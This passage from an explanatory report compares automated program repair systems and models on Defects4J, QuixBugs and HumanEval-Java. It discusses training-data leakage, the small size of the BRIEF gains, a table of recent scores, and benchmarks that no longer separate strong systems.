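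The benefit of BRIEF is less certain. It adds 17 percentage points to RepairAgent's score on Defects4J and 14 to ReinFix's, but only 7 to each on the newer bugs. Su and colleagues say that leakage has not much affected their results, but 7 points is only three bugs. Even if BRIEF lost none of the bugs that the original systems had repaired, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. RepairAgent with BRIEF also beats plain ReinFix on Defects4J but loses to it on the newer bugs.

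Collections of new bugs quickly go out of date. RWB's 44 bugs were new to GPT-3.5, but a current model may have trained on all of them. Su and colleagues could not run the test for GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model they also used, because nobody had yet built a benchmark of Java bugs from after its release.

### Current scores

The RepairBench scores above date from September 2024. A later summary, *RepairBench Leaderboard of Frontier Models for Program Repair*, names the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best model. Both predate today's models, so the ranking is now useful mainly for its method.

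More recent results come from the makers of repair systems and from Wizwand, a website that collects published scores. Wizwand lists scores for BoostAPR, a 32-billion-parameter repair model, on all three benchmarks, with one patch per bug. The QuixBugs score comes from its *Automated Program Repair on QuixBugs-Java 40 bugs* and the other two from its overview of repair benchmarks.

| Benchmark | System and model | Conditions | Plausible | Correct |
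|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | TraceRepair, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 673 single-file bugs, faulty line given, up to 40 model calls per bug | 452 (67%) | 392 (58%) |
| Defects4J | ReinFix with BRIEF, GPT-6-Luna | All 835 bugs, repair location given | 407 (49%) | 327 (39%) |
| Defects4J | BoostAPR | 835 bugs, one patch | 24.8% | not reported |
| HumanEval-Java | BoostAPR | 164 bugs, one patch | 84.5% | not reported |
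| QuixBugs (Java) | BoostAPR | 40 bugs, one patch | 95% | not reported |

The two highest Defects4J scores are not directly comparable, because the TraceRepair evaluation left out bugs that span several files and told the system which line was faulty. In a smaller experiment that gave TraceRepair only the faulty method, the number of correct repairs fell from 177 to 171, so knowing the exact line made little difference there.

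QuixBugs no longer separates strong systems. Most scores on Wizwand's list are between 85% and 100%, and a 5-point difference is only two programs. ChatRepair with GPT-3.5, an old model, ranks first at 100%, ahead of SWE-agent with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 85%. ChatRepair gives the model feedback from failed tests and lets it try again, so it may have tried more than one patch for some bugs.

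HumanEval-Java is also running out of unrepaired bugs. A system that scores 84.5% leaves only about 25 of the 164 unrepaired, whereas the best model in the 2023 comparison repaired 70, even with ten candidates per bug. Adding tests, as EvalRepair-Java does, doesn't make the bugs harder to fix or remove their solutions from the internet.

Defects4J still separates strong systems. With the same model, GPT-6-Luna, the number of correct repairs ranges from 59 for RepairAgent alone to 327 for ReinFix with BRIEF. Using the same model partly controls for exposure to the public fixes, because the training data is the same, but a system that gives the model more information about a bug may also make the fix easier to recall.
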